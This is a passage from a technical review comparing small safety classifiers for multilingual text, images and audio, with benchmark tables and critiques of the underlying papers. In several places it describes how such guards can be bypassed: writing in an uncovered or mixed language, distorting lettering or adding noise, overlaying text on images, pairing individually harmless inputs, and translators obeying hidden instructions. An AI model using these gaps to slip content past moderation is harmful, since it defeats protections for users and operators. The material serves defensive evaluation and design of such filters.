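The amount of training data in each language doesn't explain the pattern. Korean had more than three times as many examples as French, yet the small guard did much worse in Korean. Indonesian also had more examples than French but came last at every size, so the Indonesian part of the test may be harder, or its labels may follow a different standard.

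On model responses, the drop in F1 was more even across languages. The 0.6B guard's F1 was 0.027 lower than the 8B guard's in English and 0.042 lower on average in eight other languages. Those eight include German, Dutch, Polish and Portuguese, which are much better represented in training text than many of the languages in RTP-LX.

The report says that the guards support 119 languages and dialects, but the prompt test covers 40 languages and the response test covers 17. For languages in neither test, support means that the underlying model was trained on text in the language.

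### Training on translated examples

Most labelled collections of harmful prompts are in English, so developers often translate them. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, did this for 16 languages besides English:

1. They took WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and answers, and had several models assign categories of harm to each example.
2. They translated it with two open models, the 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct for the nine languages it supports and the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB for the others.
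3. They copied each English label to its translations, which gave 1.47 million examples.
4. They added about 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled directly.
5. They trained guards of 7 and 0.5 billion parameters on the combined data.

The two guards score similarly on the team's own test, which covers the 17 training languages, with an F1 for harmful requests of 0.871 for the 7B guard and 0.838 for the 0.5B. On tests from other sources, the smaller guard does about as well as the larger one in English but often does worse in other languages.

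| Test | English, 7B | English, 0.5B | Other languages, 7B | Other languages, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.736 |
| RTP-LX | 0.913 | 0.923 | 0.832 | 0.716 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.630 |
| XSafety | 0.721 | 0.703 | 0.353 | 0.332 |

MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which the guards saw in training. One plausible explanation is that a 7B model retains some knowledge of these languages from its original training, while a 0.5B model has room for much less. Both guards do badly on XSafety outside English, so extra parameters don't help everywhere.

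Training on real conversations helps a small model, but it doesn't replace training on translations. On external multilingual tests, the 7B guard had an average F1 of 0.746 whether it was trained only on translations or only on real conversations. The 0.5B guard scored 0.700 with translations, 0.651 with real conversations and 0.704 with both. The translated set was more than three times as large, so part of its advantage over real conversations may come from the amount of data. Adding real conversations also raised the 0.5B guard's recall on a second group of harmful texts from 74.8% to 78.8%.

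Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to find bad translations and removed them, which made one of their large guards worse on most tests and the other better. They suggest that removal can hurt because clumsy translations resemble the messy text in some benchmarks.

The method stops where good translators stop. The team left out low-resource languages because no open model translated into them well enough.

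### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to get around that limit by training on a few languages and relying on their similarity to others. The idea is that XLM-RoBERTa gives similar internal values to sentences in related languages, so a classifier trained on Hindi should also work for Marathi. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They translated MultiJail into 100 languages and ran every sentence through XLM-RoBERTa. For each language, they averaged the resulting lists of numbers into one list.
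2. They grouped the 100 lists into eight clusters with k-means, a method that puts each item with its nearest cluster center. One cluster has Spanish, French and Romanian, another has Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and another has Swahili, Hausa and Somali.
3. They picked one or two widely used languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12.
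4. They trained two versions of XLM-RoBERTa, with 279 and 560 million parameters, to give a safe or unsafe verdict.

The vocabulary table makes up 69% of the smaller model and 46% of the larger. The larger model still needs only about 1.1 GB at 16 bits.

CREST does nearly as well in languages it never trained on as in English. Over six tests, the larger CREST model's average F1 was 0.863 in English and ranged from 0.826 (Icelandic) to 0.863 (Javanese) in 11 low-resource languages it had not trained on. It also matched the 0.5B PolyGuard in French, Italian and Portuguese, which PolyGuard had trained on and CREST had not.

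Separate experiments support transfer between languages. A model trained only on Hindi reached an average F1 of 0.839 on Assamese, against 0.847 for a model trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than a model trained on Sindhi, 0.861 against 0.856. Translators handle Hindi better than Sindhi, so the Hindi examples may have been of higher quality.

The evidence for clustering itself is weaker. On six Indian languages, training on Hindi gave an F1 of 0.863 and training on Chinese gave 0.827, so the related language was clearly better. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, Chinese gave 0.858 and Hindi 0.851, almost no difference. Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen by number of speakers, so the clusters may add little beyond variety. Their stated reason for using eight clusters also can't be right. They say they chose the number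 with the highest inertia, the total squared distance from items to their cluster centers, but inertia is always highest with a single cluster.

The larger problem is that four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a detector can't lose points for false alarms on them. Half the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmless, and a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.667.

| Language | Average of six tests, larger model | JBB-Behaviors, larger model | JBB-Behaviors, smaller model |
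|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.863 | 0.781 | 0.704 |
| Slovenian | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.712 |
| Marathi | 0.856 | 0.734 | 0.711 |
| Georgian | 0.850 | 0.742 | 0.697 |
| Hausa | 0.839 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Icelandic | 0.826 | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Thai | 0.847 | 0.686 | 0.624 |
| *Flagging every prompt* | *about 0.89* | *0.667* | *0.667* |

The 0.89 is based on the assumption that about half the prompts in the sixth test are harmful. It is higher than the larger model's average in any of these languages. On JBB-Behaviors, the smaller model does little or no better in Hausa, Icelandic or Thai than a rule that blocks everything. The team has released only the smaller model. CREST does transfer something across languages, but these averages can't show that it separates harmful from harmless prompts well enough for use.

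### Trimming the vocabulary to one language

A service that works in a single language can delete most of the vocabulary table. Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, shrank XLM-RoBERTa separately for Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. They first trained it further on text in the target language, then removed half its layers, narrowed the rest, and shortened the vector for each token from 768 numbers to 456. Finally, they kept only the 40,000 most frequent tokens in that language.

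The last step cut the model from 131 million parameters to 35 million by removing 210,000 rows of 456 numbers each. Average F1 over four tasks, including sorting texts by topic and marking names, was 0.8326 before the step and 0.8327 after. Smaller vocabularies worked for some languages but not for others.

The earlier steps did reduce accuracy. The full-size model adapted to each language had averaged 0.865. The loss was largest for Maltese, which had the least training text, and smallest for Slovak, which had the most.

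None of these tasks is threat detection, but trimming should work there for the same reason. If a token never appears in the service's language, its row is never used, and deleting it changes nothing. Rarer words that lose their own token break into smaller pieces, which could reduce accuracy somewhat. Cutting the vocabulary of the 86M Prompt Guard to 40,000 tokens would leave a table of 31 million parameters and a total of about 117 million, well under half the original size, but the model would run no faster.

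Attackers can choose the language they write in, a problem that topic classifiers don't have. If the protected model handles 100 languages and its guard covers only Slovak, an attacker can write in any of the other 99. The operator then has to identify each prompt's language correctly and either reject prompts in other languages or send them to a multilingual guard. Prompts that mix languages make this harder. Kumar and colleagues report that on a test of such prompts, the 7B PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.886, down from 0.941 on the English versions, and the 0.5B PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.841, down from 0.944. Both guards were trained on 17 languages, and a guard trained on only one would probably lose more.

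### Translating the input first

Another option is to translate every prompt into English and run an English guard on the translation. Bansal and Mishra mention that existing systems often do this, but neither they nor Kumar and colleagues compare it with a multilingual guard. Some of their results are indirect evidence of how well it might work.

On MultiJail, the 0.5B PolyGuard scored 0.944 in English and 0.736 in other languages, so a perfect translator would raise its score in those languages by up to 0.21. IndicSafe, a set of prompts written for South Asian languages, also has an English version. The larger CREST model scored 0.818 on the original prompts and 0.849 on the English version, while the 0.5B PolyGuard, which is about the same size, scored 0.897 in English. These scores suggest that good translation plus a strong English guard could beat a small multilingual guard reading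 the original prompts by about 0.08. But the English text came with the dataset, and a fast translator working on live traffic would make more mistakes.

Translation mistakes can be severe. When Kumar and colleagues tried TowerInstruct on Hindi, which it doesn't support, GPT-4o judged 1,691 of the 1,725 translations to be bad. Translators can also soften harmful text. Bansal and Mishra instructed their translation model to keep the meaning and tone of each sentence, because a milder version might no longer look harmful.

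Translation is also slow on ordinary hardware, because a translator writes about as many tokens as it reads. On the 50 GB-a-second desktop from the earlier example, TowerInstruct at 4 bits would need at least 7 seconds for a 100-token prompt, while DistilBERT classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds. Small translators built for one pair of languages would be faster, but a service would need one for each language and have to pick the right one. A generative translator might also follow an instruction hidden in the text instead of translating it, as the language model in *Confidently Wrong* obeyed instructions addressed to the judge.

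### How far to trust translated tests

Most of the multilingual scores above come from tests translated from English. Translation seems to preserve the labels. Kumar and colleagues paid fluent speakers to check 50 items in each of 16 languages. The speakers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their verdicts on a translation almost always matched their verdicts on the English original. Agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it was only 0.76 for Japanese. The speakers agreed with one another much less, at 0.46, so doubts about what counts as harmful were a bigger source of error than translation in that test.

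A translated test can still overstate how well a guard trained on translations performs. The guard may learn patterns specific to machine translation, which won't help it on text that people write. The risk is greatest when the same system translated both the training and test data. Bansal and Mishra used the same group of translators for CREST's training and test data, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using Qwen's translation models for both its training data and its Chinese tests. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by using GPT-4o for the test data and other models for the training data.

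Translation also can't add what the English source lacks, such as local slurs, scams or political taboos. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of harmful questions tied to particular cultures, the smaller CREST model had an F1 of 0.694 and the larger one had 0.568. Because all the questions are harmful, these scores correspond to recalls of 53% and 40%. Bansal and Mishra read this result as a sign of the limits of translated data.

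In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test with no translation at any stage. They collected 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, and had GPT-5 extract safety rules from each in its original language. Language models then wrote prompts and answers directly in that language. The test has 20,000 items in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately.

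Its "seed" prompts plainly violate a rule, and each is paired with a nearly identical harmless prompt. The "refined" prompts hide the violation inside what looks like professional or bureaucratic correspondence. The table shows the results beside each guard's average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks.

| Guard | F1, older tests | Seed prompts caught | Harmless seed prompts flagged | Refined prompts caught |
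|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.43 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.67 | 48% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.69 | 44% | 6% | 4% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.77 | 67% | 22% | 21% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 0.79 | 83% | 13% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.71 | 94% | 27% | 72% |

Guards that do fairly well on older tests miss at least a third of the plain violations here, and the Qwen guards miss nearly all of the disguised ones. These results are a reason for caution about claims of coverage, but language is probably not the main cause of the misses. The 0.6B and 8B Qwen guards do almost equally badly, even though the larger one is much better in most languages on RTP-LX. Many of the rules also concern the duties of AI developers, which ordinary guards were never trained to enforce.

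The two best guards in the table had an advantage. Zhao and colleagues gave the exact rule for each prompt to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a written policy as input. They trained their own guard, BabelGuard, on 31,000 examples from the same process that produced the test. Still, BabelGuard's 1.5-billion-parameter version shows that a small model can learn such rules in 13 language settings at once, given examples in each. It scored 57% on refined prompts while flagging only 5% of harmless ones.

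Llama Guard 3 1B's results look wrong, and the team may have run it with the wrong prompt format. It flagged harmful and harmless prompts equally often and also did poorly on the older tests. In other evaluations, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that it flagged 11.5% of harmless English prompts, and Fedorov and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.94 in nine languages.

BabelSafe also replaces one artificial source with another, since language models wrote the prompts and five of them voted on the labels. Discarding every item on which fewer than four agreed removed ambiguous cases of the kind that real traffic contains. Ten native speakers judged each of 80 items per language and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time, so small differences between guards on this test mean little.

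## Screening images and audio with small models

The guards covered so far read only text. Many chatbots also accept pictures and speech, so an attacker can photograph a request or read it aloud. Some risks appear only when inputs are combined. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" beside a photo of a person standing on a rooftop, which together suggest a suicide risk.

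Developers can screen pictures and recordings in three ways.

| Design | What goes in | What the detector computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to text | Words read from the image or transcribed from speech | A text detector's usual score | Everything in the picture or recording that isn't words |
| Classifier on an encoder | Pixels or a sound wave | An encoder condenses the input into a list of numbers, and a small added network scores each category | Harm outside its categories, and harm that depends on an accompanying message |
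| Multimodal guard | Images, sound and text together | A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens and gives a verdict | Kinds of harm and languages that its training data lacked |

Converting images and audio to text is the easiest option to add, because the operator keeps the existing text detector with its languages and thresholds. But the converter makes mistakes, and attackers can cause them with distorted lettering or background noise. Conversion also takes time, since a speech recogniser writes its output token by token.

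### How an image becomes tokens

*ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma team, 2025) describes the usual way for a network to read an image. The network divides the image into non-overlapping squares called patches, flattens each into a list of numbers, and processes the lists as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

The team built its guard, ShieldGemma 2, on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a general model that resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels. Gemma divides the image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters processes all the patches together. Gemma then averages the results in groups of 16, leaving 256 tokens for the language model to process along with the text.

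A network uses each parameter about once per token, so the encoder does roughly 400 million × 4,096 = 1.6 trillion multiplications per image. DistilBERT, the 66-million-parameter text encoder from earlier sections, does about 22 billion on a full 512-token window, or 74 times fewer. Gemma's language model then does about another 1.6 trillion to read the 256 image tokens and a policy of about 140 tokens. A desktop CPU that does 200 billion multiplications a second would take about 16 seconds per image, while a GPU that does 10 trillion would take a third of a second. Both estimates are low because they leave out the comparisons between patches. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies the number of patches by 4 and the number of comparisons by 16.

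A simple image classifier needs much less computation because it uses a smaller network and a smaller picture. An encoder with 86 million parameters that reads images of 224 by 224 pixels in 16-pixel patches processes only 196 patches. This takes about 17 billion multiplications, which the same CPU would finish in less than a tenth of a second. But shrinking the picture loses detail. A screenshot 1,120 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of five, so letters 15 pixels tall become 3 pixels tall. The classifier may still recognise a gun, but it can't read instructions for making one, so it needs a separate text reader.

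ShieldGemma 2 checks an image against one policy per request. The image tokens are the same each time, so Google's team recommends keeping them in memory. To check an image against three policies, the model then processes the image once and the text of each policy once.

### Single-purpose filters and SafeVision

Older image filters usually look for one kind of content, such as nudity or violence. Others use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to compare a picture with the text of a policy. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes these filters as fast but poor at judging context, and limited to fixed categories, so they must be retrained to detect a new kind of harm. They are still a serious baseline, because Xu and colleagues found that small vision-language models (language models that accept images) often do worse at moderation than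 traditional classifiers.

The SafeVision guard is built from vision-language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The operator supplies a written policy and asks for a label, with or without an explanation. SafeVision was 92.0% accurate on the VisionHarm-T test and 91.3% accurate on VisionHarm-C. The SafeVision paper reports that these results are 8.6% and 15.5% above GPT-4o's.

VisionHarm-C is better evidence than VisionHarm-T. To build VisionHarm-T, the team filtered 400 million web images and kept harmful ones only if four vision-language models agreed on the category. One of the four was the 8B model that SafeVision is built on, so the test favours images that this model could already recognise. People labelled the 2,863 images in VisionHarm-C, although image generators made 2,213 of them.

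Xu and colleagues also shortened the guard's answers by turning each category name into a single token. This and similar changes to the output format cut response time by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.3%. They report the resulting time as about 300 milliseconds per image in one place and under 100 in another.

### Copying a large model's judgment of images

Labelled harmful images are much scarcer than labelled harmful text, so Google's team made its own. An image generator produced about 10,000 images for each of three policies, which covered sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. The prompts combined a topic with a setting, a region and an artistic style. The team added 120,000 real images from a web collection of about 10 billion, which it found by running a text classifier over the captions and keeping images whose captions scored above 0.1 on at least one policy.

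Gemini 2 Flash, a larger Google model, then labelled the images according to the written policies. ShieldGemma 2 learned to answer yes or no on half of the examples and to add a short reason on the other half. In use, it converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score, so the operator can choose a threshold.

The team tested the guard on about 500 generated images per policy. The table gives F1.

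| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Gemma 3 before training (4B) | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 0.886 | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Dangerous | 0.937 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| Violent | 0.850 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.570 |

GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but only 40% of the images it flagged were violent under Google's definition. The test images came from the same kind of pipeline as ShieldGemma 2's training images, which helps ShieldGemma 2. On 603 images from UnsafeBench, an outside collection that the team relabelled to fit its policies, ShieldGemma 2's F1 on sexual content was only 0.642, though still higher than GPT-4o mini's 0.571.

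Few of the UnsafeBench images broke the other two policies, so the team reported false alarm rates instead. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of images as violent, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4o mini and 42.7% for Gemma 3. It wrongly flagged 11.3% as dangerous, more than GPT-4o mini (7.7%) or Gemma 3 (6.2%). It caught all of the dangerous images, while the other two models caught 80%, but there were too few dangerous images for the difference to mean much.

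Adding borderline images to the training data raised F1 from 0.913 to 0.937 on dangerous content and from 0.823 to 0.850 on violence. To make these images, the team wrote prompts that the first ShieldGemma, a text guard, misjudged according to a Gemini-based rater, and generated pictures from those prompts.

ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time, without the conversation around it. Its stated scope also excludes harm that arises from text laid over a picture, so a threat written across a harmless photo needs another detector.

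### Shieldstral's one-token answer

In August 2026, the French company Mistral AI released a smaller guard that accepts text, an image or both. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 3 billion parameters that treats every moderation task as a yes-or-no question. The model's input consists of an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself. The model makes one pass, and the software reads only the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a score with the same formula as Prompt Guard 2. An operator can change the policy by writing a different question. At 16 bits each, the parameters take about 6 GB, and according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on one GPU with 16 GB of memory.

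The team trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were text that a language model rewrote to specification, and 4.5 million included images. Public datasets define harm in incompatible ways, so the team converted each one into questions and answers. It also paired the same content with two similar questions. For example, a text about setting fire to a house while people sleep gets a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for a related category. These pairs teach the model to answer the specific question instead of saying "yes" to anything unpleasant.

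Rewriting images at that scale is difficult, so the team varied the questions about them instead. A language model produced about 2,000 phrasings, roughly 30% of them reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" Most of the harmless examples came from ordinary photo collections.

On a validation set of unfamiliar, fine-grained categories, a version trained only on public data had an F1 of 0.611. Adding the rewritten text raised that to 0.844. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0% while precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so part of the gain came from flagging more content. The team then averaged the parameters of these two versions with those of a general Mistral model, which raised precision to 92.0% and F1 to 0.887.

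The next table combines the team's main results with rival scores from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

| Tests | Guard | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Shieldstral | 3B | 0.849 |
| Text | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 0.849 |
| Text | Qwen3Guard | 8B | 0.840 |
| Text | Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4B | 0.833 |
| Text | Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 0.691 |
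| Images and image-text pairs | Shieldstral | 3B | 0.838 |
| Images and image-text pairs | OmniGuard | 7B | 0.776 |
| Images and image-text pairs | LlavaGuard | 7B | 0.716 |

On text, Shieldstral ties on F1 with a model nearly seven times its size that also writes out its reasoning before each answer. The larger model scores slightly higher on unfamiliar policies, at 0.941 against Shieldstral's 0.913. These F1 scores were measured with Shieldstral's threshold at 0.5, so they don't show how the guards would compare at a 1% false-positive rate.

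The image comparison uses UnsafeBench, VLGuard and a test set that LlavaGuard's developers made. LlavaGuard came first on its own test with 0.814, though some of the test's images were no longer available. A model's purpose also affects its ranking. Zhu, Wen and colleagues ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision on the same three sets, and it classified every image as safe, scoring an F1 of 0. Meta designed it to judge what a user and a chatbot say about an image, and these tests contain no conversations.

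### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of a recording keeps only the words, without the speaker's voice, the tone or any other sound. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) lists harms that a transcript misses, including gunfire, screams, a cloned voice of a public figure, and sexual content in a child's voice. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds hostility and urgency, which speakers often convey by tone alone.

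AudioGuard divides the work between a sound detector and a content detector:

1. SoundGuard passes the recording through a speaker encoder, a network that condenses a voice into a list of numbers. A small added network scores cues such as a child's voice, a particular celebrity or an explosion. The team mostly kept the encoder fixed and trained only the added part.
2. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper-Large-v3, an OpenAI speech recogniser. TextGuard, a version of Gemma 3 that the team trained further, then scores the transcript on 15 categories of harm.
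3. A list of rules combines the scores. A rule applies only when every cue it names reaches its threshold, so an operator can block a public figure's voice spreading misinformation and still allow that voice on other topics.

The team can therefore change a policy by editing rules, without retraining either detector. Transcripts contain recognition errors, so the team also trained TextGuard on text converted to speech and back, which raised its accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%.

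Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and compared AudioGuard with general models that process the recording directly. An answer counts as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right.

| System | Speech part of AudioSafetyBench | Average of seven tests | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.1% | 1.42 s |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.0% | 3.25 s |
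| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 67.2% | 2.54 s |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 57.5% | 1.83 s |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 52.4% | 0.82 s |

The times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include network delay. The team ran AudioGuard on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, but it probably doesn't need that much. Whisper-Large-v3 has about 1.55 billion parameters and the Gemma model behind TextGuard has 1 billion, so together they would take about 5 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The 1.4-second delay would be noticeable in a live conversation.

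On the speech test, nearly all of AudioGuard's lead comes from recognising voices. When the team scored only the content label, TextGuard got 93.6% right and Gemini 3 got 93.4%. The general models had to name the celebrity exactly, while SoundGuard chose from a list of identities it had learned. On the four outside benchmarks, AudioGuard led the best rival by 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

Some of the paper's results also conflict. On a set of recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard scored 89.0% on both labels together, but SoundGuard scored only 79.0% on the sound label alone. A system can't get both labels right more often than it gets one of them right, so the averages in the table above are uncertain. The benchmark also exaggerates how much a transcript misses in ordinary traffic, because the team kept only harmful recordings that standard transcript filters had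 failed to flag.

AudioGuard was fairly robust to background noise, which lowered its accuracy on the speech test from 83.2% to 79.3%. It was more sensitive to its thresholds. Its average accuracy over the three parts of AudioSafetyBench was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5 and more than 80% at 0.3 or 0.7, but it fell to 40.4% at 0.9 and 35.8% at 0.1.

### One guard for text, images and audio

OmniGuard replaces the separate parts with one model that reads text, images, video and audio. Zhu, Wen and colleagues started from the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, and collected more than 210,000 examples that already had safety labels. For each example they gave a larger or more specialised model the content, the correct verdict and the category of harm, and asked it to explain the verdict. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B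 for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B for sound. The students then learned to produce all three parts, with a loss that adds up the error on each:

*L* = *L*(verdict) + *L*(category) + *L*(explanation)

Unlike in the distillation described earlier, the verdict here comes from the dataset, and the teacher supplies only the reasons for it. The teacher's misjudgments therefore can't cause a harmful example to be labeled safe. But when the dataset's label is wrong, the teacher writes a justification for it, and the student learns both the wrong label and the justification.

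The table gives average F1 for the original 7B model and for both students.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | OmniGuard 7B | OmniGuard 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (5 tests) | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| Images (3 tests) | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Video (2 tests) | 0.665 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| Audio (2 tests) | 0.548 | 0.658 | 0.651 |

The 3B guard's average score on text is 0.014 lower than the 7B's, and its scores elsewhere are almost the same. The paper contradicts itself on which size scored 0.752 on images and which scored 0.749. The gaps on some individual text benchmarks are larger and go in both directions. On WildGuardMix, whose prompts include jailbreaks, the 3B scored 0.702 and the 7B scored 0.786. On ToxicChat, the 3B did better, scoring 0.670 to the 7B's 0.582.

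The team also trained a 7B guard on the labels alone. Adding the explanations to the training data raised F1 by 0.012 to 0.021 on each kind of input. That is a small gain for a guard that has to write an explanation with every verdict, which Zhu, Wen and colleagues acknowledge slows it down.

In another experiment, the team left one kind of input out of the training data and then tested the guard on that kind. F1 on images was 0.768 without training images and 0.783 with them. The scores were 0.766 and 0.789 on video, and 0.847 and 0.881 on text. So a developer with few labelled images may still get a usable image guard by training on other inputs, provided the base model already understands images. Scores on spoken versions of text prompts fell when the team removed text from the training data.

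*GuardReasoner-Omni* describes guards built from the same two base models and trained to reason briefly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues first trained them on 181,000 examples with explanations from larger models. They then sampled eight answers to each example and kept the examples that had both right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning on these examples rewarded correct verdicts. It also penalised reasoning longer than 250 tokens, but only when the answer was fully correct, so the model could still reason at length about cases it got wrong. The average output of the 3B guard fell from 278 tokens to 177, and its F1 on prompts rose from 0.853 to 0.862.

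| Prompts | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.838 | 0.820 |
| Images | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Video | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Audio | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| All | 0.862 | 0.864 |

Only video shows a clear benefit from the larger size. On model responses the two were level as well, at 0.728 and 0.729.

These averages count every example equally, so the largest tests affect them most. Almost half of the image prompts come from one collection, SPA-VL. The 3B guard scored 0.993 on it after training on other examples from the same source. On the three image collections that Calvi and colleagues used for Shieldstral, the GuardReasoner-Omni guards average 0.741 and 0.760. That is about the same as OmniGuard and well below Shieldstral's 0.838, although the three teams ran their tests separately.

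The audio average also makes the guards look better than they are. Both guards scored 0.999 or higher on two of the five audio tests, but Qwen3-Omni, a general model with no special safety training, scored 0.998 on both, so those tests barely distinguish a guard from a general model. On MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech, the 3B guard scored 0.422 and the 7B guard 0.454. OmniGuard scored about as low, at 0.418 and 0.437.

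Even 177 tokens of reasoning take a long time to generate on ordinary hardware. A 3-billion-parameter guard model takes up about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so a desktop with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second needs at least 30 milliseconds per token. At that speed, 177 tokens take at least 5.3 seconds, plus the time to process the image. Shieldstral is the same size but generates only one token per verdict.

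OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni cover text, images and audio, but neither has a version with fewer than 3 billion parameters. A set of separate detectors could be much smaller. DistilBERT (66 million parameters), the small image encoder described above (86 million), the small version of Whisper (244 million) and a speaker encoder (about 20 million) total roughly 416 million parameters, and each could run on a CPU. But separate detectors would let the rooftop photo and its caption through, since each is harmless alone, and a rule that combines their scores can't help when both scores are low.

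### Reusing the protected model's work

A service that runs its own multimodal model already pays to encode each image. PIShield, described earlier, reuses the internal values of the protected language model to detect injections in text, and Alibaba's AAIG team (2026), in *PGuard*, extends the idea to images. PGuard leaves the protected model unchanged and reads its internal values at several layers. For each token *t*, it computes a weighted average of the lists *h* from those layers:

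*x_t* = Σ *g_t,i* × *h_t,i*

The weights *g* add up to 1, and PGuard sets them separately for each token because the layer that best reveals a threat varies by input. A small classifier then turns *x* into a probability for each category of harm. Image and text tokens are in the same sequence, so the protected model has already combined the picture with the words when PGuard reads these values.

The simplest version of PGuard judges each token separately, while others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total response time. With a 9-billion-parameter model, its average F1 was 0.836 on text prompts and 0.741 on prompts with images. On the image prompts, HiddenDetect, which also reads internal values, scored 0.638 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.474. PGuard can also escalate flagged content to a slower reasoning guard.

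PGuard's added part is small, but a developer can't run it alone because it relies on the protected model to process images. Like PIShield, it works only for services that run their own model.

### Languages and images together

Most of the evidence on languages and images comes from separate tests. All three of Shieldstral's image tests are in English. *PGuard* lists its multilingual and multimodal tests separately, and the 0.741 above is an average over prompts with images, not a score for any language.

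Calvi and colleagues come closest to a joint result. They compare how well guards that accept images perform on text prompts in different languages. The table gives F1 scores.

| Language | Shieldstral 3B | Nemotron-3.5-Safety 4B | OmniGuard 7B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.569 |
| Spanish | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.692 | 0.498 |
| Chinese | 0.835 | 0.877 | 0.653 | 0.446 |
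| Korean | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.361 | 0.524 |
| Arabic | 0.779 | 0.831 | 0.400 | 0.515 |
| Indonesian | 0.555 | 0.770 | 0.311 | 0.428 |
| Others | 0.687 | 0.837 | 0.283 | 0.480 |

Shieldstral is the best of the four in English and Spanish but drops sharply in Indonesian and in the less common languages grouped as "others". Nemotron-3.5-Safety, only slightly larger, loses just 0.05 between English and the "others", so a guard of 3 or 4 billion parameters can work across many languages and accept images too. OmniGuard drops the most, even though it has more than twice Shieldstral's parameters. Its average on English images is almost no help in predicting how it would handle a picture with Korean writing on it. The gaps are smaller when the guards judge model responses, where Shieldstral scores 0.884 in English and 0.885 in the "others".

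To screen a meme in Indonesian, a guard has to recognise the letters, understand the language and connect the words with the picture. Its score on Indonesian text suggests that it would often fail to understand the language, even if it did the other two steps as well as in English.

For audio, Kang and colleagues did combine the two, translating 1,350 examples into each of 16 languages and generating the speech again in the same kind of voice. TextGuard, trained only on English, had an F1 of 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French, 0.621 in Chinese and 0.562 in Hindi. Training still helped in every language: TextGuard scored 0.21 higher than the original 1-billion-parameter Gemma in English and 0.13 to 0.17 higher in the others. These scores cover only the content detector, so they don't show whether SoundGuard recognises a child's or celebrity's voice as well when the speaker uses another language.

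## Whether small detectors recognise new kinds of attack

Attackers keep inventing new ways to phrase a prompt, so a detector has to recognise styles of attack that were missing from its training data. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of this ability because developers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle the prompts and set some aside for testing. The training and test prompts then come from the same datasets, so a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

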